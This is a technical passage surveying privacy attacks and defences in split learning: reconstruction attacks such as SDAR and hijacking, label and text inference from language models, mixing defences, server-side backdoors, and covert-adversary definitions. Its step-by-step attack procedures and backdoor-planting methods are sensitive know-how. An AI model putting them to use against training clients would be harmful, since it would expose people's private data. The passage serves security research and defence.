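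Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Mixology*, assume an "honest-but-curious attacker" that sees all smashed data and gradients, knows the server's layers and may know how the defence works. The attacker wants "to reconstruct sensitive information about the client's private training data". They test their defence, which mixes the activations of several texts, against four reconstruction attacks and against attacks adapted to it. They describe an earlier family of defences that reshape the activations as "typically heuristic rather than formally guaranteed", but the evidence for their own defence is also experimental.

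These three papers span six years and very different defences, but all of them use "semi-honest" or an equivalent term only to describe the server's behaviour. Kanpak and colleagues found that four earlier papers combining split learning with computation on encrypted data also lacked a formal security definition and proof. Their own paper includes both, so a paper can describe the server's behaviour as semi-honest and also prove security under a formal definition.

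#### What an assumption can miss

The gap has already led to a leak. In an earlier protocol, Khan, Nguyen and Michalas had the client encrypt its activations but send the server two unencrypted gradients, one with respect to the server's weights and the other with respect to its output. Since the server had a single linear layer, the first gradient was the second multiplied by the activations. Nguyen and the same two colleagues later noticed that the server could recover the activations by multiplying the first gradient by the inverse of the second. The inverse can exist only if the second gradient is a square matrix, which they arranged by using batches of five records for a task with five classes. The reconstructed activations closely resembled the real ones.

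To prove security, the designers would have had to account for every message. They would have needed a simulator that produces both gradients without the data, and trying to build one would probably have exposed the problem.

A formal definition must also specify which parties the adversary controls. Lindell and Pinkas warn that semi-honest parties may still pool what they know. In their example, several parties add up private numbers by passing a running total along a line. The first party hides its own number by adding a random one, which it subtracts at the end. No single party learns another's number, but the two neighbours of any party in the middle can find its number by subtracting the total before it from the total after it.

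In the original relay form of split learning, all clients share the same *f*. A server operator who also controls one client therefore knows *f* exactly, even if both machines follow every step. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume that the server does not collude with the client. A threat model that specifies only a "semi-honest server" doesn't establish whether such collusion is possible.

#### Is the informal assumption still useful?

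The semi-honest assumption determines which experiments are relevant. Under a semi-honest server, an attack may use only the messages of a normal training run, the server's own layers and whatever auxiliary data the experiment allows. An attack in which the server sends false gradients belongs to a different experiment. Researchers who use the same rules can compare defences, and a client can check whether an experiment's conditions resemble its own.

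If an attack recovers the client's data, the protocol has leaked them, and no definition is needed to see this. When several attacks fail, the client learns only that those attacks failed with the resources they had. A list of failed attacks, like a list of security requirements, can be incomplete, and Lindell and Pinkas warn that real attackers often do something the designers did not think of.

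InstaHide, for example, blended private images with public ones and randomly flipped the signs of the pixels. It won a Bell Labs Prize, and its designers published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images. Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. They removed the effect of the sign flips by taking absolute values, grouped the encodings that came from the same private image, and solved for that image.

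A paper that assumes a semi-honest server can report which attacks were tested, what auxiliary data they had and how much they recovered. It should not call the protocol "secure in the semi-honest model" on that evidence, because in cryptography the phrase refers to a proof for a stated functionality.

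## What can a server learn while following the protocol?

To find out what a semi-honest server can learn, researchers usually run split learning normally, let the server do any extra computation, and compare the records it reconstructs with the real ones. These attacks are passive, so the client cannot detect them.

Every attack that Zhu and colleagues surveyed requires the server to know the architecture of *f*, to already have auxiliary data (data resembling the client's), or both, and the protocol provides neither.

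### Knowing only the architecture

UnSplit, which Erdoğan and colleagues published in 2021, needs no data. The server sets up a substitute *s* with the same layers as *f* but random parameters, and a blank image x̂. It then adjusts both until the substitute's output matches the smashed data Z that the client sent, by minimising

MSE(*s*(x̂), Z) + λ · TV(x̂)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between two lists of numbers. TV, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so this term favours smooth images. The server alternates between improving x̂ with *s* fixed and improving *s* with x̂ fixed, because adjusting both at once often worked badly.

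Inverting one image took between one and five minutes on a personal computer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the reconstruction error was 0.048 when the client had one layer and 0.098 when it had six. The server also gets a working copy of the client's layers. When joined to *g*, the copy classified 97% of new digits correctly with one client layer, close to the original network's 98%, but only 63% with six. Images also leaked when the client's layers were still untrained, so the first batches are exposed too.

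UnSplit's weakness is that many combinations of image and parameters fit the same smashed data. In the toy network from the first section, the client computes z = ax and sends 6. The true values, a = 3 and x = 2, fit this output, but so do a = 1 and x = 6. The layer structure and the preference for smooth images rule out some wrong answers, but they rule out fewer as *f* gets deeper.

Zhu and colleagues tested UnSplit on a harder target, a 20-layer image network (ResNet-20) trained on CIFAR-10. The attack failed at every cut they tried, with errors of about 0.067 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Guessing the same plain grey square for every CIFAR-10 image would give an error of about 0.06.

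### Adding similar data

A server operator often has auxiliary data. For example, an operator who offers to train a chest X-ray classifier can download public chest X-rays. PCAT, an attack that Gao and Zhang published in 2023, uses such data together with the server's own layers.

The server trains its substitute on labelled auxiliary records so that the substitute and *g* together predict the right labels. Since *g* has adapted to the real client's activations, a substitute that works with *g* should produce similar activations. The server then trains a decoder to turn the substitute's activations back into images, and applies this decoder to the smashed data. Liu and colleagues explain that the substitute trains alongside the real client, so it follows the successive versions of *g* instead of matching only the final one.

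PCAT fails when the substitute solves the task differently from *f*. The substitute's activations then suit *g* but do not resemble the client's, so the decoder reconstructs the server's own images well and the client's badly. SDAR, an attack by Zhu and colleagues that first appeared in 2023 and was presented at a conference in 2025, addresses this problem.

#### How SDAR works

SDAR adds two discriminators, networks that learn to tell two kinds of input apart. The paper calls the substitute a "simulator", which is unrelated to the simulator in the definition of security. For each batch, the server does the following:

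1. It carries out the protocol correctly. It receives Z and the labels Y, updates *g* and returns the true gradient.
2. It takes auxiliary records X′ with labels Y′ and trains the substitute *s* so that *g*(*s*(X′)) predicts Y′. It keeps *g* frozen during this step.
3. It trains a decoder *r* to recover X′ from *s*(X′). The server has X′, so it can measure the decoder's mistakes.
4. It trains the first discriminator, D₁, to distinguish *s*(X′) from the client's real smashed data Z. It also adjusts *s* to fool D₁.
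5. It trains the second discriminator, D₂, to distinguish the images *r*(Z) from real auxiliary images, and adjusts *r* to fool D₂.
6. It applies *r* to Z and keeps the result as its reconstruction of X.

Freezing *g* in step 2 keeps the server honest, since the protocol lets only the client's data change *g*. It also forces *s* to adapt to *g*. The substitute and the decoder minimise

L(*s*) = ℓ(*g*(*s*(X′)), Y′) + λ₁ · BCE(D₁(*s*(X′)), 1)

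L(*r*) = MSE(X′, *r*(*s*(X′))) + λ₂ · BCE(D₂(*r*(Z)), 1)

The binary cross-entropy (BCE) is small when the discriminator wrongly classifies its input as real. The weights λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.00001 are small, so fooling the discriminators has only a small effect on training. In the vanilla form, the decoder and discriminators also receive the labels.

The hardest standard test was split level 7, where the client runs seven of the network's nine blocks (15 layers, about 125,000 parameters) and the server runs the remaining five layers (about 149,000 parameters). The client and the server had the same number of images, with no overlap. The table gives the mean squared error on the client's CIFAR-10 images in the vanilla form of split learning.

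| Attack | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.066 |
| PCAT | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| SDAR | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.021 |

At level 7, SDAR's error is 0.021, which is 63% lower than PCAT's. A typical pixel is off by about 15% of the brightness range, and the objects in the reconstructed images are easy to recognise. The images are only slightly worse than those from an attack that sends the client false gradients. PCAT's reconstructions are hardly better than a grey square, but these results come from Zhu and colleagues' own version of the attack, because PCAT's code was not public at the time.

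Of the parts of SDAR that were removed for testing, the first discriminator reduces the error most. Removing it raises the error at level 7 from 0.021 to 0.058, while removing the second discriminator or having the server ignore the labels raises it only to 0.023.

The attack also takes little compute. Training on and attacking one batch of 128 images took 0.17 seconds on half a high-end graphics processor, compared with 0.13 seconds for PCAT and almost two hours for UnSplit.

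### What makes reconstruction harder

Moving the cut deeper helps, as the table shows, but the client has to do more of the computation. Zhu and colleagues also tried level 9, where the server has only 650 parameters and split learning no longer saves the client much work. SDAR's error was still falling when training ended.

Narrower layers also help protect clients. The SDAR attack works better against wide layers, which Gupta and Raskar recommended, because wide layers send the server more numbers about each image. Earlier attacks did well partly because researchers tested them on wide, shallow client networks.

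Limiting the server's auxiliary data protects clients less than they might hope. When the server had 5% as many images as the client, SDAR's error at level 7 was 0.030 instead of 0.021. On CIFAR-100, removing ten of the 100 classes from the auxiliary data raised the error from 0.022 to 0.033. Hiding the architecture of *f* hardly helped either. When the server knew only the sizes of the input and output of *f* and used a plainer network as its substitute, the error on CIFAR-10 was 0.026.

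In these experiments, the server still had labelled images from the same collection as the client's. SDAR cannot use auxiliary data with classes that aren't in the client's task, so Zhu and colleagues could not test it with images from a different collection. A hospital with scans of a rare disease may therefore be harder to attack, but nobody has measured by how much.

Using several clients gives modest protection. When ten clients each held different classes from a set of larger photographs and took turns, the error rose from 0.030 to 0.042. The server knows which client sent each batch, so it could also collect suitable auxiliary data for each client.

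### Labels that the client keeps

In the U-shaped form, the client keeps the labels and the last layers, *h*, but it must send the server a gradient that depends on the labels.

Suppose *h* is a single layer with a weight vector w_c for each class c, and let u be the server's output for one record. The layer turns u into predicted probabilities p_c. With the usual loss for classification, the gradient for w_c is (p_c − y_c)u, where y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the predictions for three classes are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the second is correct, the three gradients are 0.2u, −0.5u and 0.3u. Only the true class's gradient is a negative multiple of u, so a server that sees these gradients can identify the label.

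Erdoğan and colleagues inferred labels with perfect accuracy in this setting. Their server tries each possible label in a copy of the client's final layer with random weights and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the client's. The attack requires the client to have only one final layer and to send gradients from one record at a time. Their algorithm also compares gradients for the layer's weights, but in the U-shaped form described earlier the client sends only the gradient with respect to u.

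That gradient leaks information too. With two classes, it equals (p₁ − y₁)(w₁ − w₂), where p₁ − y₁ is negative for every record of class 1 and positive for every record of class 2. The gradients of the two classes therefore point in opposite directions, so the server can sort the records into two groups without knowing the weights. One record with a known label tells it which group is which. If the label says whether a patient has a disease, the server learns every patient's diagnosis. Liu and colleagues describe attacks on two-class tasks that use the direction or size of the gradients, and later attacks that handle more classes by clustering.

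To infer labels, SDAR's server also trains a substitute for *h* and uses it to classify the client's records. The server replaces some auxiliary labels (20% in the CIFAR-10 test) with random ones to stop this substitute from memorising the auxiliary data. At level 7, Zhu and colleagues inferred 98.7% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and reconstructed the images with an error of 0.025, little worse than in the vanilla form. PCAT inferred 15%, where guessing gets 10%. SDAR's label accuracy was lower on tasks with more classes, at 74% on CIFAR-100 and 37% on a set with 200 classes.

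For the U-shaped experiments, Zhu and colleagues tried several settings for each dataset and reported the best. A real server does not have the private images to compare against, so it would have to judge the results by eye. It could therefore choose images or settings that give somewhat worse results than the paper's.

A server may also try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is sensitive if the client is, say, an addiction clinic. Liu and colleagues describe an attack in which the server joins a pre-trained network to its own layers and studies how the combined network responds to records that network has and has not seen.

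### Reading text from a language model

With language models, the server often knows the initial weights of the client's layers. The labels are also the text shifted by one position, so a server that infers them has all the text except the first token.

Liu and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this. The SIP attack uses the smashed data. The server runs public text through its own copy of the client's starting layers and trains a network to turn the resulting activations back into text. This works because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. TAG and LAMP use the gradients instead. The server guesses a text, computes the gradient it would produce with the original last layers, and adjusts the guess until the gradient matches the one it received. BiSR combines both approaches.

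Chen and colleagues ran all four attacks in 2026 on two small language models and measured the results with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, possibly with gaps. If the private text is "the patient has a rare disease" and the attacker recovers "the patient had rare disease", the score is 0.73.

Without a defence, on the model Qwen3-1.7B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SIP scored 0.76 and the gradient attacks TAG and LAMP each scored 0.74. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, SIP scored 0.62 and the gradient attacks scored between 0.45 and 0.48. The U-shaped form did not prevent any of these attacks. It lets clients keep the labels, but SIP needs only the smashed data.

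BiSR scored lowest of the four attacks in every undefended test, although Liu and colleagues describe it as more accurate than attacks that use only one direction. It may not work well on these models, or it may have been run with poor settings. A low score can therefore result from a weak attack as well as a strong defence.

### Defences that change the smashed data

Several defences change what the client sends so that it reveals less, but they come with no proof of how much still leaks. Their designers publish them, so a fair test must use a server that knows the defence and adapts to it.

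#### Reducing the correlation with the input

Distance correlation measures how strongly two sets of data depend on each other, and is 0 only if they are independent. The client can add it to the training loss as a penalty on the dependence between Z and X:

(1 − α) · ℓ(*g*(*f*(X)), Y) + α · dCor(*f*(X), X)

A larger α gives privacy more weight and the task less. Erdoğan and colleagues found that this barely weakened UnSplit. With three client layers, its reconstruction error rose from 0.065 to about 0.08 on MNIST and from 0.177 to 0.181 on a set of clothing images. The server's copy of the client's layers was still about as accurate as the original.

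Zhu and colleagues gave SDAR's substitute the same penalty so that it would learn to hide information the same way the client did. The results on CIFAR-100 at level 7 were as follows.

| α | SDAR's error | Accuracy on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 0.041 | 94% |
| 0.8 | 0.043 | 75% |

They conclude that the defence is not viable, because the images are still recognisable at α = 0.8. That seems right for a client that needs its images to stay secret. But at α = 0.4 the reconstruction error almost doubled while accuracy fell by two points, so the penalty does remove some detail. The table shows accuracy on the training data, and the loss on new images may be larger.

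Dropout breaks the simple test for duplicate records from the previous section, but it did less against SDAR. When the client dropped 40% of activations and the server used the same dropout in its substitute, SDAR's error rose only from 0.022 to 0.024, while training accuracy fell from 96% to 86%.

#### Sending fewer numbers

LightSplit, by Cihangiroglu and colleagues, has the client multiply the smashed data by a fixed random matrix before sending them, which can shrink 4,096 numbers to 512. The server knows the matrix and uses it to restore the original size, but some information is lost. If the client projects two numbers onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), then (5, 0) and (0, 3.75) both become 3, and the server cannot tell which pair the client had.

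An attacker with similar data can often fill in what the projection removes, because real images produce only some of the possible activations. The projection is also deterministic, so identical records still look identical to the server. Cihangiroglu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the activations of records in the same class towards their average. They say the method gives no formal guarantee.

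In a test of SDAR on CIFAR-10 in the U-shaped form at level 4, the projection raised the attack's error from 0.008 to 0.016. Adding a moderate penalty raised it to 0.026, but a stronger penalty gave only 0.019. Zhu and colleagues' attack had an error of 0.025 at level 7 with no defence, so the defence with the moderate penalty helped about as much as moving the cut three blocks deeper. Depending on the compression, the network lost 3 to 6% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 14% on CIFAR-100.

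The attacker on LightSplit stretched the data back and then ran SDAR unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' attacker went further by training its substitute with the client's penalty, so an attack better adapted to LightSplit might recover more.

UnSplit returned black images, and its error was identical for every compression level, penalty and random matrix tested. This suggests that the search failed in the same way each time, so we can infer little from these results about how much information remained.

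Pulling the classes together may also help a server infer the labels, because it makes clustering easier. Cihangiroglu and colleagues leave label leakage out of scope.

#### Mixing texts together

MixGuard, by Chen and colleagues, hides the activations of a private text among those of other texts. The client sends several weighted sums of these activations, using secret weights chosen so that it can undo the mixing later.

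Suppose the private activation is 5 and the activation of another text is 4. In MixGuard, the client computes 3 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 23 and 2 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 18, whose difference is the private activation, 5. A server that received 23 and 18 could subtract them, so the client mixes the two sums again with a second secret matrix before sending them. The server runs its layers on the results and returns the outputs. The client then reverses both mixing steps. This would give the exact answer if the server's layers were linear, but they are not, so the client corrects the error with a small additional network trained on public text. MixGuard also inserts secret random tokens into the text and adds noise to the gradients.

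On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, the attacks scored as follows.

| | No defence | Simple mixing | MixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIP | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| TAG | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| LAMP | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| BiSR | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Correct answers by the trained model | 46.9% | 46.1% | 45.5% |

MixGuard did best against SIP and kept nearly all of the model's accuracy. Its secret tokens matter a lot, since SIP scored 0.27 without them. Chen and colleagues report that MixGuard also withstands attacks adapted to it.

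The design still lets the server check guesses about the client's text. The client has to be able to undo the mixing, so the private activations are always a weighted sum of the messages it sends. A server that knows *f* can compute the activations of a guessed text and check whether they are any weighted sum of those messages. Each message contains thousands of numbers and there are only a few messages, so a wrong guess would almost never pass. At the start of fine-tuning, a server that owns the original model knows *f* exactly. The secret tokens make guessing harder, because the server has to guess them too. None of the four attacks in the table uses this check.

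### What the assumption is worth to a client

A server that follows the protocol sends the client correct gradients and does not steer the client's layers towards revealing more. This protects the quality of the trained model but does not keep the client's data confidential, because the attacks in this section work even when the server follows the protocol.

With plain split learning, a client that fine-tunes a language model should assume that a curious server can recover much of the text, especially if the server's operator supplied the model. A client that trains on ordinary images should assume the same if the operator can get similar ones. A client is less exposed if its data is unusual and the network is cut at a deep, narrow layer. Zhu and colleagues know of no attack that works when the server has neither the model architecture nor similar data, and they call it an open question whether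 one is possible. But the client cannot check what data the operator has.

The client also cannot take back what it has sent, so a server that keeps the smashed data, the labels and the successive versions of *g* can try new attacks on them years later. In 2021, UnSplit would have recovered nothing useful from a client that trained ResNet-20 with a cut at level 7, but a server that kept its records from that training could run SDAR on them today.

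## What more can a server do by breaking the protocol?

A server that breaks the protocol can use its control of the gradient, described in the first section, to train the client's layers for its own purposes.

In 2020, Pasquini and colleagues used this power to make the client produce smashed data that the server could decode. They call this the feature-space hijacking attack. The feature space is the set of values that the client's layers can output. The server needs auxiliary data that resemble the client's, but no labels, and it does not need to know the architecture of *f* or the client's training task.

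### How hijacking works

The server trains three networks of its own. An encoder *e* turns records into arrays of the same size as the smashed data, and a decoder *r* turns these arrays back into records. A discriminator D estimates the probability that an array came from the encoder and not from the client. The discriminator replaces *g*, the layers the server was supposed to train.

The attack uses three losses, where X is the client's batch and X′ is a batch of auxiliary records:

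L(*e*, *r*) = MSE(*r*(*e*(X′)), X′)

L(D) = log(1 − D(*e*(X′))) + log D(*f*(X))

L(*f*) = log(1 − D(*f*(X)))

The first loss is small when the decoder can undo the encoder. The second is small when the discriminator gives the encoder's arrays a number near 1 and the client's a number near 0. The third is small when the discriminator instead gives the client's arrays a number near 1.

1. The client sends its smashed data Z = *f*(X) as usual.
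2. The server improves *e* and *r* on auxiliary records.
3. The server trains D to distinguish *e*(X′) from Z.
4. The server computes the gradient of L(*f*) with respect to Z and sends it to the client in place of the agreed gradient.
5. The client updates *f* as usual.

The server can carry out step 4 without knowing *f* or X, because L(*f*) depends on them only through Z. After enough steps, *f* produces arrays that look like the encoder's, and the server reconstructs X by applying *r* to Z. SDAR, the passive attack from the previous section, also trains a discriminator, but uses it to make the server's substitute behave more like *f*, whereas hijacking makes *f* behave more like the server's encoder.

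A client with one parameter shows why this works. Suppose the client computes *f*(x) = ax with a = 3, and its records are 1, 2 and 3, so it sends 3, 6 and 9. The server does not know a or the records, but it has similar records that average 2. The server chooses the encoder *e*(x) = 10x, so its own arrays average 20, and its decoder divides by 10. Instead of using a discriminator, it compares averages with the loss (average of Z − 20)².

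The client's average is 6, so the gradient for a is −56, and a step size of 0.01 raises a to 3.56. After 50 steps, a is about 9.9. The client now sends roughly 10, 20 and 30, and the server divides by 10 to get the records. If the client's records averaged 2.5, a would settle at 8 and every reconstructed value would be 20% too small, so the auxiliary data should resemble the client's.

In a real network, the discriminator compares much more than averages, but even a perfect match does not guarantee a correct reconstruction. If the client's layer computed 40 − 10x, the records 1, 2 and 3 would become 30, 20 and 10, the same three values as before, but the server would decode them as 3, 2 and 1. The server cannot compare *f*(x) with *e*(x) for each private record because it does not have the records. The evidence that hijacking works therefore comes from experiments.

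The U-shaped form does not prevent the attack. The server sends made-up inputs to the client's last layers, ignores the gradient that comes back, and sends its own gradient to *f*. Pasquini and colleagues also expect the attack to work in split federated learning, perhaps better than in the original form, because the server receives more smashed data at a time.

### What hijacking recovers

In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, the attack needed about 1,000 training steps to accurately reconstruct handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, about 2,000 for handwritten characters from 1,623 classes, and about 3,000 for photographs of celebrities' faces. A hijacking server could therefore finish early in a run of 20,000 steps, the length Zhu and colleagues used to train their networks.

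The final reconstruction errors were almost the same at four different cut depths, although deeper cuts took longer. SDAR's error, by contrast, grew with each deeper cut. This is probably because deeper layers in ordinary training tend to discard details that the task does not need, while a hijacked *f* learns to keep whatever the decoder uses.

These networks were wide for the size of the images, which favours the attacker. Zhu and colleagues later ran the attack on the narrower ResNet-20 at level 7, and the attack still produced good images. Depth alone is therefore a poor defence against hijacking, but the experiments don't show how well a cut that is both deep and very narrow would protect the client.

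#### How similar the auxiliary data must be

Pasquini and colleagues attacked the celebrity photographs using a different collection of faces as auxiliary data, which covered ages from 0 to 116 and several ethnic groups. The celebrities were mostly white and closer in age. The error was almost as low as when both sides had pictures from the same collection. When they swapped the two collections, the server reconstructed infants and black-and-white pictures, although the celebrity collection contained neither.

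The attack also worked when the server's data lacked a class. In tests on handwritten digits, the server's data lacked one of the ten digits each time. The reconstruction error was usually only slightly higher for the missing digit than for the others. Zero was the exception, but the reconstructed zeros were still recognisable.

In a harder test, the client had everyday pictures from 200 classes and the server had pictures from only ten. The reconstructions had altered colours and missing details, but Pasquini and colleagues judged them good enough to threaten the client's privacy. They also reconstructed a client's images from a varied collection of about 10,000 skin lesions when the server had a separate, less varied set of 900. A hospital therefore cannot rely on unusual images for protection if a smaller public collection shows the same kind of subject. In all of these tests, the server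 had images of the same general kind as the client's, and the experiments did not cover text or tables.

#### Extracting one attribute

If a server wants to learn only one attribute of each record, such as the patient's sex, it can replace the decoder with a classifier and train the encoder so that the attribute is easy to read from its output. The discriminator pulls *f* towards this encoder as before. This attack requires auxiliary records labelled with the attribute.

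On the two collections of faces, the server inferred with over 90% accuracy whether a picture showed a man or a woman, in fewer steps than full reconstruction. In another test, the client had photographs of 40 people and the server identified the person in every picture. That test favoured the server, which needed labelled photographs of the same 40 people. An operator who wants to know whether certain people are among a clinic's patients might well have such photographs.

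### Why distance correlation did not stop it

The distance-correlation penalty, which discourages dependence between the smashed data and the input, raised SDAR's error somewhat, but a hijacking server can overpower it.

The client applies the penalty locally, so the server cannot remove it. But the client adds the penalty's gradient to the gradient from the server, and the server decides how large its own gradient is. Suppose the penalty pushes one of the client's parameters up by 10 and the server's loss pushes it down by 2, so the parameter goes up by 8. If the server multiplies its loss by 25, the loss pushes the parameter down by 50, and the parameter goes down by 40.

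Pasquini and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A penalty weight of 100 did not affect the attack. Much larger weights, up to 10,000, hindered it, but the client could then hardly learn any task, including its own. When the server multiplied its loss by 25, the attack succeeded even against these weights.

The client could limit the size of the gradients it accepts, but this would also weaken an honest server's gradients, so the model would learn less from the data.

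The server can also avoid the conflict by choosing an encoder that keeps the penalty low. Pasquini and colleagues trained an encoder and decoder on faces for both low distance correlation and accurate reconstruction. The distance correlation fell as low as in a network trained only to minimise it, yet the decoder could still recover the faces, because a neural network can find patterns that distance correlation misses. A server that steers *f* towards such an encoder would help the client reduce its penalty while making the data readable.

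The penalty is also weak against attribute inference. An attribute such as sex takes up very little of the smashed data, so the client can remove most of the other information and still reveal it.

### Planting a backdoor

A malicious server can also damage the model, for example by planting a backdoor in it. A network with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer of the attacker's choice when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. A face recognition system with a backdoor might identify anyone wearing a particular badge as an employee. The client would not notice this by measuring accuracy on ordinary pictures.

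If the server runs its own layers for every prediction, it can return wrong answers without a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful when someone else will run the finished network and the attacker can only submit inputs.

#### Through the gradient

Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, tried to plant backdoors by altering training in vanilla split learning. In their first method, the server runs a pretend client on its own images, half of which carry the trigger and a false label, and mixes the pretend client's loss into the gradient it sends to the real client. In the second method, the server passes half of the real client's smashed data through a network meant to make them look as if the images had contained the trigger.

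The experiments favoured the server, which knew the client's architecture, had auxiliary data from the same collection and used a large trigger that covered about 8% of a handwritten digit. The first method reached a success rate of 100% on digits. On images of clothing and on CIFAR-10, a few runs with very shallow cuts reached almost 80%, but most runs failed, especially with deeper cuts. The second method failed in almost every test.

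Tajalli and colleagues explain the failures with the chain rule. The gradient for a weight is the gradient at the layer's output multiplied by the layer's input. The server controls the output gradient, but the input comes from the client's own records, none of which contain the trigger, so the client's layers never learn to respond to it.

This also explains why hijacking can succeed where these backdoors fail. Hijacking only has to change how *f* processes the client's own records, which *f* receives in every training step. A backdoor depends on how the network processes a pattern that *f* never received in training.

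Digits were probably an exception because a few client layers leave such simple images almost unchanged, so the trigger reaches the server's layers, which have learned to react to it. Follow-up tests support this explanation. The attack worked equally well on handwritten letters and on digits with fewer training images, but it still failed on clothing with only five classes. Retraining only the last layer on clean digits also weakened the backdoor, cutting its success rate from 100% to 57%.

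These results do not show that split learning is safe from backdoors. *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yu and colleagues later planted backdoors from the server with a high success rate and no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) explains that this server used a shadow model, a network of its own that guides how it manipulates the client's gradients. The chain-rule argument therefore explains why two particular methods failed, but a server with a better method can get around it.

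#### After training

In the attack by Pu and colleagues, the server follows every step of U-shaped split learning and records the smashed data. It sends no false gradients, and it changes its own layers only after training has ended.

1. The server uses auxiliary data to build a substitute for the client's first layers. It needs only about 10% as many records as the client has.
2. It uses the substitute to find the parts of the smashed data that matter most for the trigger.
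3. It does not have the client's labels, so it sorts the network's intermediate results into clusters and picks a point that represents the class it wants the trigger to produce.
4. It retrains its layers to send the trigger to that point. It also trains them on the recorded smashed data so that ordinary inputs still give the right answers.

In tests with three datasets and three networks, the backdoor usually worked and had little effect on accuracy on ordinary inputs. The server did not need to know the architecture of the client's layers.

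Checking the gradients cannot reveal this attack, because every message during training is correct. Whether the attack breaks a secure training protocol depends on who should receive the server's layers. If the client should receive the whole trained network, a server that hands over altered layers violates correctness. If the server is allowed to keep its layers, it could alter them after training even in the ideal world, where a trusted party would give it those layers. Security against a malicious server during training would then not protect the client from this attack. The client would also need some assurance about the layers the server uses later.

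### What deviation adds to a passive attack

Khan and Michalas describe a trade-off between passive attacks, which are harder to detect, and active attacks, which give the attacker more control. For reconstructing images, the extra control helps less than researchers once thought, since the passive attack SDAR produced images nearly as good as those from hijacking.

SDAR also leaves the agreed task intact. When Zhu and colleagues compared it with the hijacking attack, the loss on the client's own task fell much faster under SDAR. A hijacked client may end up with a poor model and become suspicious, so Zhu and colleagues consider SDAR the greater risk in practice.

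The conditions of their comparison suited SDAR, because both servers had images from the same collection as the client's. The two attacks require different things from the server and affect the client differently.

| | SDAR | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary data | Similar records with labels for the client's task | Similar records, with labels only for inferring an attribute |
| Knowledge of the client's task | Needed | Not needed |
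| Effect of a deeper cut | Larger reconstruction error | Slower attack, with nearly the same final error |
| Information in the smashed data | Whatever the agreed task preserves | Whatever the server trains *f* to preserve |
| Effect on the agreed task | None | Slower learning or failure |

Suppose a client is training a network to recognise smiles. A server operator with a large collection of unlabelled faces could hijack the training, but would have to label the pictures before running SDAR. The difference is smaller for tasks with large public labelled datasets.

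A server that breaks the protocol can also choose what to extract. A passive server can infer attributes by classifying the images it has reconstructed, but only attributes that survive in the smashed data. If a network learns to detect fractures, its deeper layers may lose most of the information about a patient's identity. A hijacking server can train *f* to keep that information. Against such a server, narrowing the cut should protect whole images better than single attributes, because an attribute contains much less information.

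Both kinds of extraction are easier if the server controls how long training lasts. By reporting false validation errors, it can keep the client training until the reconstructions are good enough, using more steps to compensate for a deeper cut. The client can prevent this by fixing the number of steps in advance, but 3,000 steps were enough to reconstruct faces, and many training runs are longer.

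With language models, hijacking should add less to what the server can read, because passive attacks already recover much of the text. Corrupting the model may then be the more serious additional threat, because a client that fine-tunes a model usually intends to use it.

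## Can clients catch a server that deviates?

Hijacking takes at least about a thousand training steps. A client that notices the attack before then can stop sending data, and an operator who expects clients to notice may decide not to attack.

### The covert adversary

Aumann and Lindell turned this kind of deterrence into a definition of security. They had in mind companies, governments and other organisations that would cheat if they could get away with it but cannot accept the embarrassment of being caught. Under their definition, each protocol has a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1, and the honest parties must detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. Cheating may still succeed, and the cheater may learn private data.

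Whether the risk of detection deters a server depends on what it gains by cheating and what it loses if caught. Suppose the probability of detection, ε, is 1/2, and the server gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 3 if caught. The expected value of cheating is 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 3 = −1, so a server that maximizes expected value follows the protocol. For a gain G and a loss L, cheating has a negative expected value if ε is greater than G/(G + L), here 1/4. If the data were worth 20 to the server and the loss were still 3, ε would have to exceed 20/23, or about 0.87.

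Detection is hard to define. Aumann and Lindell reject a definition that calls an adversary covert if its messages look honest and requires a protocol to withstand only such adversaries. The honest parties may not know the test that would expose an adversary. If the protocol prescribes particular tests, the adversary knows them too and may get around them. The definition would also offer no protection from an adversary who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of exposure.

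A fixed minimum rate of detection does not work either. Nobody can catch a party in more than 1% of runs if it cheats in only 1% of them. The definition therefore ties detection to the amount of cheating:

Pr[detection] ≥ ε · |Pr[D(IDEAL) = 1] − Pr[D(REAL) = 1]| − μ(n)

As in the malicious model, IDEAL and REAL are the results with and without a trusted party. D is any efficient algorithm for telling them apart, and μ(n) is negligible. The difference between the two probabilities measures how much more the adversary achieves than a trusted party would allow. If that difference is 0.2 and ε is 1/2, the honest parties must detect cheating in at least 10% of runs. The inequality must hold for every efficient adversary, including one that does not care about being caught.

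The definition also requires detection accuracy, which means honest parties almost never accuse someone who did not cheat. Without this requirement, a guilty party could blame any accusation on a fault in the protocol.

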